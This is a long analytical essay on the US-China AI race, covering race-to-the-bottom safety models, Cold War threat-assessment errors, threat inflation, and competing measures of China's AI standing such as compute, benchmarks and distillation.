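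Drexel bases his case on what China is doing now rather than on the prospect of a dictator with superintelligence. China already has a large domestic market for AI surveillance and censorship tools, and it exports them. He thinks democracies have been slow to develop alternatives and that American technology companies often accommodate authoritarian customers abroad. A technical lead alone would not change that, and he does not claim it would. He proposes that the United States and its partners set up a fund for democratic technology equal to 15% of Beijing's estimated spending on authoritarian technology.

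There is a good case that Chinese leadership in AI would lead to worse surveillance. But which country leads matters much less if people lose control of the system. A superintelligence with harmful goals would be just as dangerous to Americans even if an American company had built it.

### Whether hurrying costs less than losing

Some analysts argue for haste for reasons other than beating China. In Perry World House's collection of papers *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate. Faster development would shorten that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that rapid development is already making developers cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. Kreps's argument also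 depends on the uncertainty ending when AGI arrives, which might not happen, because AI systems are harder to count than missiles and tests of their abilities are unreliable.

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in *AI & Society*, presents a simple mathematical model of cutting corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

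The model also includes a parameter called enmity, *e*, for how much the teams mind losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. When enmity is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and enmity is 0.5. The leader's capability is 0.7 and the follower's is 0.5, so the lead is 0.2. If the follower chooses a safety level of 0.2, its score is 0.3. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.4, which also gives a score of 0.3, and the leader wins ties. The chance of disaster is then 60%.

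The follower could win by setting its safety level slightly below 0.2, but winning that way would be worth just under 0.2 to it. Losing is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by cutting safety further. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the follower could win at just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

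| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Doubling the lead cuts the risk from 60% to 20%, which supports Aschenbrenner's case for a "healthy lead". He thinks the leading country may need to stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems are safe, which a two-year lead would allow but a two-month lead would not. Halving the enmity also cuts the risk to 20%, which supports diplomacy.

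The last row is a problem for the strongest form of the fourth premise, because people who think a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe have the most reason to gamble on safety. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this from Eric Schmidt, the former NSCAI chair, and two co-authors, who recalled the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and feared that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

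In the model, an agreement is also attractive but hard to keep. If both teams chose full safety, the leader's result would be worth 1 and the follower's 0.5, instead of 0.4 and 0.2. But the follower could then cheat by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8. Aschenbrenner expects any treaty on superintelligence to fail because a country could gain so much by secretly breaking it. An agreement would need inspectors who could detect cheating in time.

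In their model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity tend to raise the danger. More surprisingly, better information about who is ahead does too. But the model assumes that the winner takes everything, so it is not useful to anyone who doubts that a lead will last. Its teams choose once and cannot bargain, spy, copy or attack. It also treats safety only as a disadvantage in the race, although customers and armies may prefer systems that work reliably.

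Enmity is also fixed in the model, whereas real attempts to get ahead can increase it. Suppose holding China back doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader could maintain a safety level of 0.4, the same as before. The Cairo Review essay on export controls describes a risk of this kind, arguing that the American approach could provoke a conflict and wreck progress towards a global safety framework.

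The other large omission in Aschenbrenner's plan is the risk of war. The plan requires China to watch the United States approach a decisive advantage and then accept a deal. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would go smoothly, because states have sometimes gone to war to stop a rival from pulling ahead. They also see reasons for restraint, since both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The plan also assumes that the United States would use its lead to work on safety, which having a lead does not guarantee.

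Some analysts recommend joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail. If the research made it easier to build AI safely, each country could take more care without falling behind, and whichever finished first would be more likely to know how to control what it had built.

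## How security analysts judge threats

Whether the United States should hurry depends partly on what China could do with advanced AI and what it would choose to do. Analysts judge this through a threat assessment, which covers what a rival can do, what it intends and how much harm could follow. They formed most of their habits while studying the Soviet Union, and historians can now compare many of their forecasts with what the Soviet Union built.

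### Capabilities, intentions and the worst case

Security analysts usually give more weight to what a rival can do than to what it wants, because a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build weapons. Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that even leaders content with the status quo cannot bind their successors to it. National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements of the American intelligence agencies, reflected this preference. According to *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions*, most Estimates from the Carter years dealt with Soviet strategic forces and military intentions, and Soviet political aims had no significant role in them.

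The typical error is to infer a country's intentions from its capabilities. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, notes that by the early 1960s American analysts could accept that Soviet leaders wanted to defend themselves and deter an attack. When Soviet missile forces grew in the late 1970s, analysts again tended to assume offensive aims. This error is even easier to make with AI, because a country might build a large data centre to design weapons, run office software or both, whereas an intercontinental missile has few uses besides attack.

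Analysts also tend to plan for the worst plausible case. Garthoff says the reasoning was that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. But he says nobody asked directly whether policy should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, so it was easy to mistake one for the other. From 1946 to 1952, estimates of the Soviet ability to attack usually placed the danger one and a half to two years away, even as the years passed.

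Worst cases are especially hard to identify for AI. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior security experts for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* and found none who felt confident predicting AI's effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. An analyst's worst case therefore depends heavily on whom the analyst believes.

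### Comparing the two sides

A navy of 100 ships may be strong or weak depending on the navy it faces, so analysts measure a rival's forces against their own. Remler's complaint that rankings do not show how much danger a country is in applies here, and analysts also risk comparing unlike things. Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that in the missile gap of the late 1950s, Americans compared the missiles their own government had planned and budgeted for with those the Soviet Union seemed able to build.

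Net assessment is broader, comparing the overall strengths and weaknesses of both sides and how they are likely to change. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, looks 20 to 30 years ahead. An essay published by CNAS (2025) credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early, when most of Washington expected China to become a responsible partner. If so, this shows what the method can do, though people remember successful forecasts better than failed ones. It is also nearly impossible to check a 30-year forecast in time to correct it.

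Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment closed in March 2025. *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, warned that the closure would make miscalculation with China more likely. The Pentagon later restored the office with a smaller budget, according to the *Office of Net Assessment* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

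### Mirror-imaging and secret evidence

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival thinks the way your own side does. Analysts do this because their own country is the example they know best. In a declassified estimate from the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* collection, analysts judged the accuracy of Soviet missiles partly by "US analogy". That was reasonable, since gyroscopes work the same way in both countries. Analogy is much less reliable for predicting what leaders will choose. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, American analysts expected Soviet bombers to develop in the same order as American ones, ending with a large fleet of jets like the B-52, but Soviet leaders concentrated on missiles instead. An analyst who assumes that the Chinese government must want AGI because AI companies in San Francisco do could be making the same mistake.

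Governments hide what matters most in a war, so analysts also rely on secret evidence. Outsiders cannot check this evidence, even when it is reassuring. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison heavy bombers at any of them. The White House used the pictures to refuse the Air Force extra B-52s, according to the C&E Museum. But the CIA had to protect its source, so it issued new production figures that November without explaining where they came from, and the dispute continued.

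Think tanks work mostly with public material, which readers can check. NSCAI also received classified briefings, and readers of its final report cannot tell how much its warnings depend on those briefings. Secrecy may become a bigger problem with AI. Pruet and colleagues think a rival's advances inside a small data centre could be essentially impossible to see from outside.

### The Cold War record

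The bomber gap began with an air display in 1955, at which Soviet pilots seem to have flown the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the stands more than once. Western observers thought they saw at least 20 and inferred that up to 40 existed. In March 1956 the American agencies forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, another heavy bomber, by mid-1959, but said they were not confident in these numbers. They cut their forecasts as evidence came in from the U-2 and from studies of Soviet factories. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* shows that the forecast for 1960 fell from 400–600 heavy bombers and tankers in the 1957 estimate to 100–200 in the 1958 estimate.

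By then Washington was worried about Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In 1959 Khrushchev bluffed that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs. Bird and Bird explain that American analysts needed pictures of every possible site to show that the missiles were not there. Satellites began to supply those pictures in August 1960. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers, as the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

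In 1976 a presidential advisory board that had found weaknesses in the official estimates arranged for outside experts to review the same evidence. The Harvard professor Richard Pipes chaired the best-known panel, Team B. In its report, partly reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B accused the official analysts of mirror-imaging, because they assumed that Soviet leaders shared Western ideas about deterrence. Team B also predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had 235 that year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The Soviet Union eventually built almost 500, according to The Space Review, but more slowly than Team B had predicted.

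The Senate Intelligence Committee's review, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, found that some of Team B's criticisms were valid, but that the panel on Soviet aims represented only one segment of opinion. The committee declined to judge which side's estimates were correct.

Analysts also underestimated threats. In March 1963 they saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the United States in number of intercontinental weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). Garthoff's figures show that the number of Soviet ICBM launchers leveled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965, then rose quickly. A later estimate on The Black Vault, a website of declassified documents, lists 1,527 Soviet launchers in October 1972, when the United States had 1,054.

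| Forecast | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers, mid-1959 | 700 | Never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| Backfire bombers, early 1984 | About 500 | 235 |
| Soviet ICBM force, as seen in 1963 | No attempt to match the United States | About 45% larger than the American force by 1972 |

The analysts of 1963 may have understood Soviet plans correctly before those plans changed, which is the best argument for watching capabilities rather than intentions. Garthoff also notes that analysts in the 1950s underestimated Soviet military spending, ground forces and medium bombers. These errors did not become public controversies, so the famous cases probably make analysts look more consistently alarmist than they were.

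### When planning for the worst makes sense

Sometimes the only harm in overestimating a threat is buying too much insurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 100. The expected cost, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, is 10. A hedge that costs 3 and halves the loss lowers the expected cost to 8 (3 for the hedge plus 10% of 50). The hedge is worth buying even though the loss will probably never happen.

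The hedge would be worth buying at any chance above 6%. Buying it when the true chance is 2% wastes 2, while going without it when the true chance is 30% costs an extra 12. An analyst who does not know the true chance therefore has good reason to lean towards the higher estimates.

But this assumes that the hedge has no effect on the rival. Suppose the rival sees it as a threat and responds, and the chance of the loss rises to 20%. The expected loss is now 3 plus 20% of 50, or 13, which is worse than the original 10. The hedge does more harm than good if it raises the chance above 14%, an increase of more than four percentage points. But a hedge can also deter the rival, and if it cut the chance to 5%, the expected loss would fall to 5.5.

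A provocative hedge can look wise afterwards. Once the chance has reached 20%, the expected loss without protection is 20, so 13 with the hedge seems better. Planners can add that the danger turned out to be twice what people first thought. They should compare the 13 with the 10 they would have faced if they had never hedged, but nobody can observe that outcome. Garthoff thinks American analysts overlooked this effect throughout the early Cold War. With rare exceptions, they did not consider that Soviet forces might partly be a response to American ones.

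### The security dilemma

A hedge that provokes the rival creates what Scharre, writing about military AI, called a security dilemma. Jervis contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast or colonies. When Germany built a fleet before 1914, the British foreign secretary complained that it could open the way to an invasion of Britain, whereas the British fleet could never get near Berlin. He overlooked that the British navy could seize German trade and colonies. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains how, in Jervis's "spiral model", states that want only security can still drive each other into competition.

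Even a generous offer can look like a threat. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race and then offer China a share of the benefits could arouse the same suspicion.

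The severity of the security dilemma depends largely on how much harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. In Jervis's example, opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a country behind in AI has little reason to attack the leader's programme if the benefits arrive gradually, but much more reason to strike first if a small improvement would suddenly give the leader a decisive advantage. An analyst who convinces both governments that a small improvement could be decisive therefore makes the dilemma worse, even if the analyst is right.

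### Whether race talk fulfils itself

Critics of the race framing often claim that it creates the race it describes. This is plausible because talk can influence how states understand each other's actions. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that threatening language can feed a security dilemma, especially by shaping how a rival interprets military moves. If American officials say second place would be a disaster, Chinese officials have to expect the United States to act accordingly.

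Talk of a race can also lead analysts to overlook an option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build one. The author never considered that neither might, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

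The usual reply, that China's ambitions came first, is broadly correct. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, before NSCAI existed and five years before the broad American chip controls, so American race talk of the 2020s cannot have created those ambitions. But either side can claim to be responding to the other by choosing a convenient starting date, because the United States was also pursuing military AI in those years. From 2014 the Pentagon was developing its "Third Offset" strategy, which relied on AI and autonomous systems to preserve the American advantage over China and Russia. Robert Work, later NSCAI's vice chair, was one of the strategy's main promoters.

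American policy may still have changed how much China spends and how urgently. The chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The largest round came after the controls of October 2022, as one would expect if they had provoked a response. This is not conclusive, because the fund was already growing, though the 2019 round also came after American sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. It is also evidence about controls rather than talk, because a government that has lost access to foreign chips has a reason to make its own, however people describe the contest.

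The stronger claim is that American talk will push China into a race for AGI. If so, Chinese policy should have moved towards AGI after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an American AGI programme in November 2024. The AI+ Initiative and the five-year plan that followed show a small move at most, although a secret programme would not appear in either document. The Chinese participant in Shanghai said that American race talk made it harder to argue for safety rules. This is evidence of a subtler effect, on which side wins arguments inside China, but it is one person's account, and Chinese officials also have a motive to blame Washington for their own choices.

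### Threat inflation and honest error

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. The Cato Institute's *High Anxiety* quotes Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who describe it as an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Rosenberg's definition is narrower because it requires the speaker to exaggerate knowingly. She calls it "threat emphasis" when people sincerely believe a danger is enormous and appeal to fear so that others will act. Her definition is fairer to individuals but harder to apply, because it depends on what they privately believed.

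Thrall and Cramer, in their book on the subject, compare four kinds of explanation: realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism, which looks at the shared ideas that shape what people see as threatening. The domestic politics explanation does not require anyone to be dishonest. Rosenberg notes that officials can suffer much more for doing too little about a threat than for doing too much, and an agency that exists to counter a threat needs the threat to remain serious. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* adds that American power makes ambitious foreign policies possible, and that leaders then exaggerate dangers to win public support for them. Cato favours a more restrained foreign policy, so it has a reason to find that threats are exaggerated.

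The best evidence of threat inflation is a difference between what people said in public and what they knew. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, later admitted that rousing the public against communism had sometimes required language "clearer than truth". Donald Rumsfeld told his staff to "keep elevating the threat" of terrorism, which shows that he wanted to persuade people, but not that he disbelieved what he was saying.

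Without private papers, readers can look at how an estimate changes to help judge whether the analysts were honest. Honest analysts who lack evidence may be badly wrong, as most of the agencies were about Soviet missiles, but they should revise their figures when better evidence arrives. They should also say whether a figure is their best guess or a worst case, since readers cannot otherwise tell caution from exaggeration.

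An analyst's motive is a weaker guide to whether an estimate is accurate. The Air Force gave the highest missile estimates and stood to gain the most from them. But the Army and Navy, whose low estimates were closer to the truth, also had a stake, because they were competing for the same defence budget. If an analyst's employer benefits from a threat, that is a good reason to check the analyst's numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

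The commission's 2024 AGI recommendation looks doubtful by these standards, because the evidence in its own report was much less alarming. But the commissioners may have been planning for the worst case without saying so, and nothing in the report shows that they knowingly exaggerated.

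## Measuring China's position in AI

Analysts measure China's position in AI by its research papers, spending, computing power and models' test scores. They use several measures because AI has no single thing to count, whereas American intelligence agencies could end the argument over the missile gap by counting launchers in satellite photographs. In 2026 these measures put China anywhere from ahead of the United States to behind it by a factor of 73.

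### Highly cited papers

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) publishes the best-known count of research papers, the Critical Technology Tracker. Its analysts search an academic database for papers on each technology and keep the most-cited 10%. They divide the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper by three authors in China and one in the United States counts as 0.75 for China. A country's score is its share of these papers over five years. China came first in 37 of 44 technologies in March 2023 and in 66 of 74 in December 2025.

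ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. It rates the risk as high if at least eight of the ten leading institutions are in the same country and that country's share is at least three times the runner-up's.

ASPI treats these shares as an early sign of future capability, which is reasonable for fields that publish their results. But AI companies keep many of their most valuable methods secret, and a citation does not show that anyone can manufacture what the paper describes. In August 2024 the tracker moved China into first place for research on designing and making advanced chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. This research may still lead to good chips in the 2030s, but China's lead in it did not show who had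 chips in 2026.

Chan told Congress that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. But many researchers from China work at American institutions, and ASPI would credit their papers to the United States.

### Public, private and military spending

Chan compares Alibaba's $53 billion over three years with $650 billion in one year for four American companies, an annual ratio of about 37 to 1. Dividing the American total by four gives a fairer ratio of about 9 to 1. Neither ratio measures how much computing power the money buys, and Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best American chips.

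Public spending in China is easy to overstate. The government expects to raise the headline $138 billion for its new venture capital fund over about 20 years, partly from local governments and private investors. That is about $7 billion a year across many technologies, including robotics.

Military spending is the hardest to measure. In a 2021 study, CSET researchers read procurement notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI equipment and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Bloomberg put the Pentagon's AI spending in the same period at $5 billion, but that figure covered research and development, while CSET counted purchases. CSET also could not see classified contracts, and its estimate is now mainly of historical interest.

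CSET's later data cover contracts from 2023 and 2024. According to CNAS, 70% of the entities that won AI-related contracts were newer suppliers that reported no state ownership. CNAS infers that commercial AI developers are increasingly involved in military work. The data support that, but the 70% is a share of suppliers rather than of spending, so a start-up with one small contract counts as much as a state arms manufacturer.

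### Computing power

The most careful recent estimate of Chinese compute comes from Epoch AI, a research group. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. They bought satellite pictures and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. They estimated from the cooling equipment that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They then used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips were probably inside, and concluded that about 113,000 were running.

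To compare Chinese chips with American ones, analysts convert both into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak number of low-precision operations per second by the H100's. Huawei's 910C equals about 0.76 H100s. One data center campus equals about 81,000, which is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

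That makes Colossus 2 about 14 times as large. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 32, even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact.

Cottier and Bye's other figures suggest that this example is not misleading, even though one site is a poor measure of a country and they think two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2 alone.

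The larger omission is the computing power that China uses remotely through foreign cloud services, which satellite images of China would not show. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site relaying the *South China Morning Post*, put it at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, 12 times the capacity of Horinger.

Other measures of compute give very different ratios. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and found over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 in the United States. Earlier published estimates of Chinese capacity had differed by a factor of 15. Epoch AI has also compared supplies of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and expects the gap between Huawei and Nvidia to narrow by 2028.

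| What the analysts compare | American lead in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data-centre power, United States and China | 2.3 times |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 times |
| Computing power of chips produced, Nvidia and Huawei | 25 times |
| Usable high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia and Huawei | 73 times |

Power gives the smallest ratio because it includes data centres that do no AI work and does not account for how much computing each chip does per watt. The last two rows overstate the gap between the countries because they compare companies, and Nvidia sells to customers around the world.

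Analysts who favour export controls tend to cite the larger ratios. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, calls it virtually impossible for Huawei to catch up. It argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Somala and Bye's ratio of 25, because a hundredfold increase would then take Huawei to four times Nvidia's current output. For both to be right, Nvidia's output would have to grow more than eightfold, unless the CFR figure starts from a much lower base. A weaker claim would still support the conclusion that Huawei will stay behind.

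### The gap in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between models in the simplest way, by looking back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had the same score or better. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

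By 3 December the lag had reached 93 days, although neither model had changed, because by this measure a model falls another day behind every day until its developer releases a better one. The lag also does not predict when China will reach the American level, which was 368 on that day.

On the same date, Kimi led all open-weight models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the proprietary models. An analyst who compares countries by the models anyone can download would therefore put China about three months ahead of the United States.

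The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests. Its statistical method comes from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In April 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, close to what OpenAI's GPT-5 had achieved about eight months earlier. The best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260.

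A difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If GPT-5.5 solves a hard task half the time, DeepSeek's model should solve it about 7% of the time. If GPT-5.5 solves an easy task 99% of the time, DeepSeek's model should solve it about 88% of the time, so easy tests make the gap look small. On one mathematics test, GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek's model 97%, but on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 78% and 44%.

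The choice of tests matters just as much. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, which developers cannot train on. This is a good reason to prefer its figure, though outsiders cannot check the private tests, and the figure also depends on CAISI's choice to weight the five subjects equally.

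CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, matched the overall ability of an American model from about six months earlier (December 2025) and the hacking ability of one from about four months earlier (February 2026). Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, thought the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

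| Model and date | Who measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, overall | CAISI | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, hacking | CAISI | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Raschka | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |

Raschka and CAISI use different tests, so the table does not show China catching up from eight months to two. Even tests from the same company can give different results. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that on another index from the company Raschka relied on, Kimi scored 55, ahead of three American flagships at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era,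 so one set cannot fairly compare models from several years.

All these figures also leave out unreleased models. If American laboratories hold back stronger systems for longer than Chinese ones do, the true gap is wider than the gap between released models.

### What Chinese models can do

Remler wants analysts to measure absolute danger instead. *Red Lines* draws on public benchmarks, developers' own documents and reports of misuse. CNAS puts the overall lag over the past two years at 3 to 12 months, but Remler's evidence on particular abilities is more useful than that range.

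The leading Chinese systems solved about 50% of the problems on one difficult software engineering benchmark, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved more than 55%. On another, GLM-5 scored 56.2%, slightly above GPT-5.2 but well below Opus 4.6, which scored 65%. Remler judges systems with such scores good enough for selective use in military intelligence and planning, but not for wider use. Later in the report, he cites the first benchmark as evidence that Chinese systems can handle about three-quarters of software tasks, but a score of 50% does not support that claim.

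DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on written questions about laboratory virology, where the human average was 22.6%. Safeguards were inconsistent. Tencent's models refused 98% of harmful biological questions before a new release and 6% after it, and the refusal rate recovered only after public tests had exposed the drop.

One of Remler's two charts of the hacking scores, titled "A Widening Cyber Gap", shows the best American and Chinese scores moving apart. The other compares the same kind of scores with thresholds of danger, which Chinese models are approaching, and supports his argument that a growing American lead can hide a growing threat. But some of the American scores come from developers that used their own software to help the model work through the tasks. Better software raises scores, so part of the widening gap may come from differences in testing.

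CNAS complained in June 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. The next month, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. One benchmark in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

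Such comparisons can understate what a criminal gains from a Chinese model. When CAISI measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, it ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to find the most they could do, but the public cannot use them that way. GLM-5.2 refused no requests in CAISI's trial of building attacks, and anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards it has.

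### Two months behind and fourteen times behind

In November 2026, a writer could accurately report that China was two months behind the United States in AI, citing Kimi K3.1 Pro, or that it was behind by a factor of 14, citing Horinger. The first figure compares the countries' best models, and the second compares the computing power of two large sites.

A large difference in compute can become a small difference in time. Suppose an American company has 14 units of compute and uses a tenth of it to train its best model, while a Chinese company has 1 unit and uses half. The American training run uses 1.4 units and the Chinese one 0.5, a ratio of only 2.8. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given score tenfold each year, the Chinese company can match the American model a little over five months later. Rented compute or distillation would shorten the delay further.

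This leaves the Chinese company with half a unit for customers and experiments, while the American company has 12.6, or 25 times as much. There are signs of such a shortage in China. Zhipu has said that it is "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference", meaning to answer its users' requests. Its co-founder Tang Jie said in early 2026 that the gap might be widening.

The best figure to use depends on the threat. The lag in months is the better guide for a cyberattack that needs one capable model, while the ratio of compute matters more for running millions of copies of a model or automating AI research.

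### Distillation

Distillation makes the lag hard to interpret. If Chinese companies train partly on American models' answers, the lag partly measures how fast they can copy. It cannot show how far behind they would be without copying, or what would happen if American companies managed to stop it.

Private tests do not solve this problem. They can reveal that a developer trained a model on the test questions, but skills that a model learned from another model are real and will also show up on a new test.

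Analysts can use the same score to support opposite conclusions about American export controls. CNAS treats the performance of Chinese models as the combined result of those controls and China's efforts to get around them, above all by distillation. A small gap between American and Chinese models could therefore mean that the controls failed, or that they worked and distillation made up the difference.

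Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and points to original methods that Chinese laboratories have published and American researchers have recognised. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) offers a more direct test. After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in the late summer of 2026, Chinese releases went quiet for two months, and some observers took this as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro came out and narrowed the gap with American models again. This counts against the claim that Chinese progress depends entirely on copying. But Moonshot, which developed Kimi, could have collected answers from American models before the defences improved, so a series of strong Chinese models over the next year would be better evidence.

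### DeepSeek R1 as a test of forecasting

Eric Schmidt, the former NSCAI chair, said in May 2024 that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind, apparently counting from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model of this kind. Schmidt had overestimated the lead by a factor of five or more, at least for this type of model.

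The reaction went too far the other way. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, as investors worried that good AI no longer needed many chips. Much of the alarm came from the $5.6 million that DeepSeek had given as the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek had stated that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

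Some commentators also concluded that export controls had failed. But DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 controls and could legally sell to China until the US government tightened them a year later. R1 was therefore evidence of a gap in the first rules, but much weaker evidence about the later ones.

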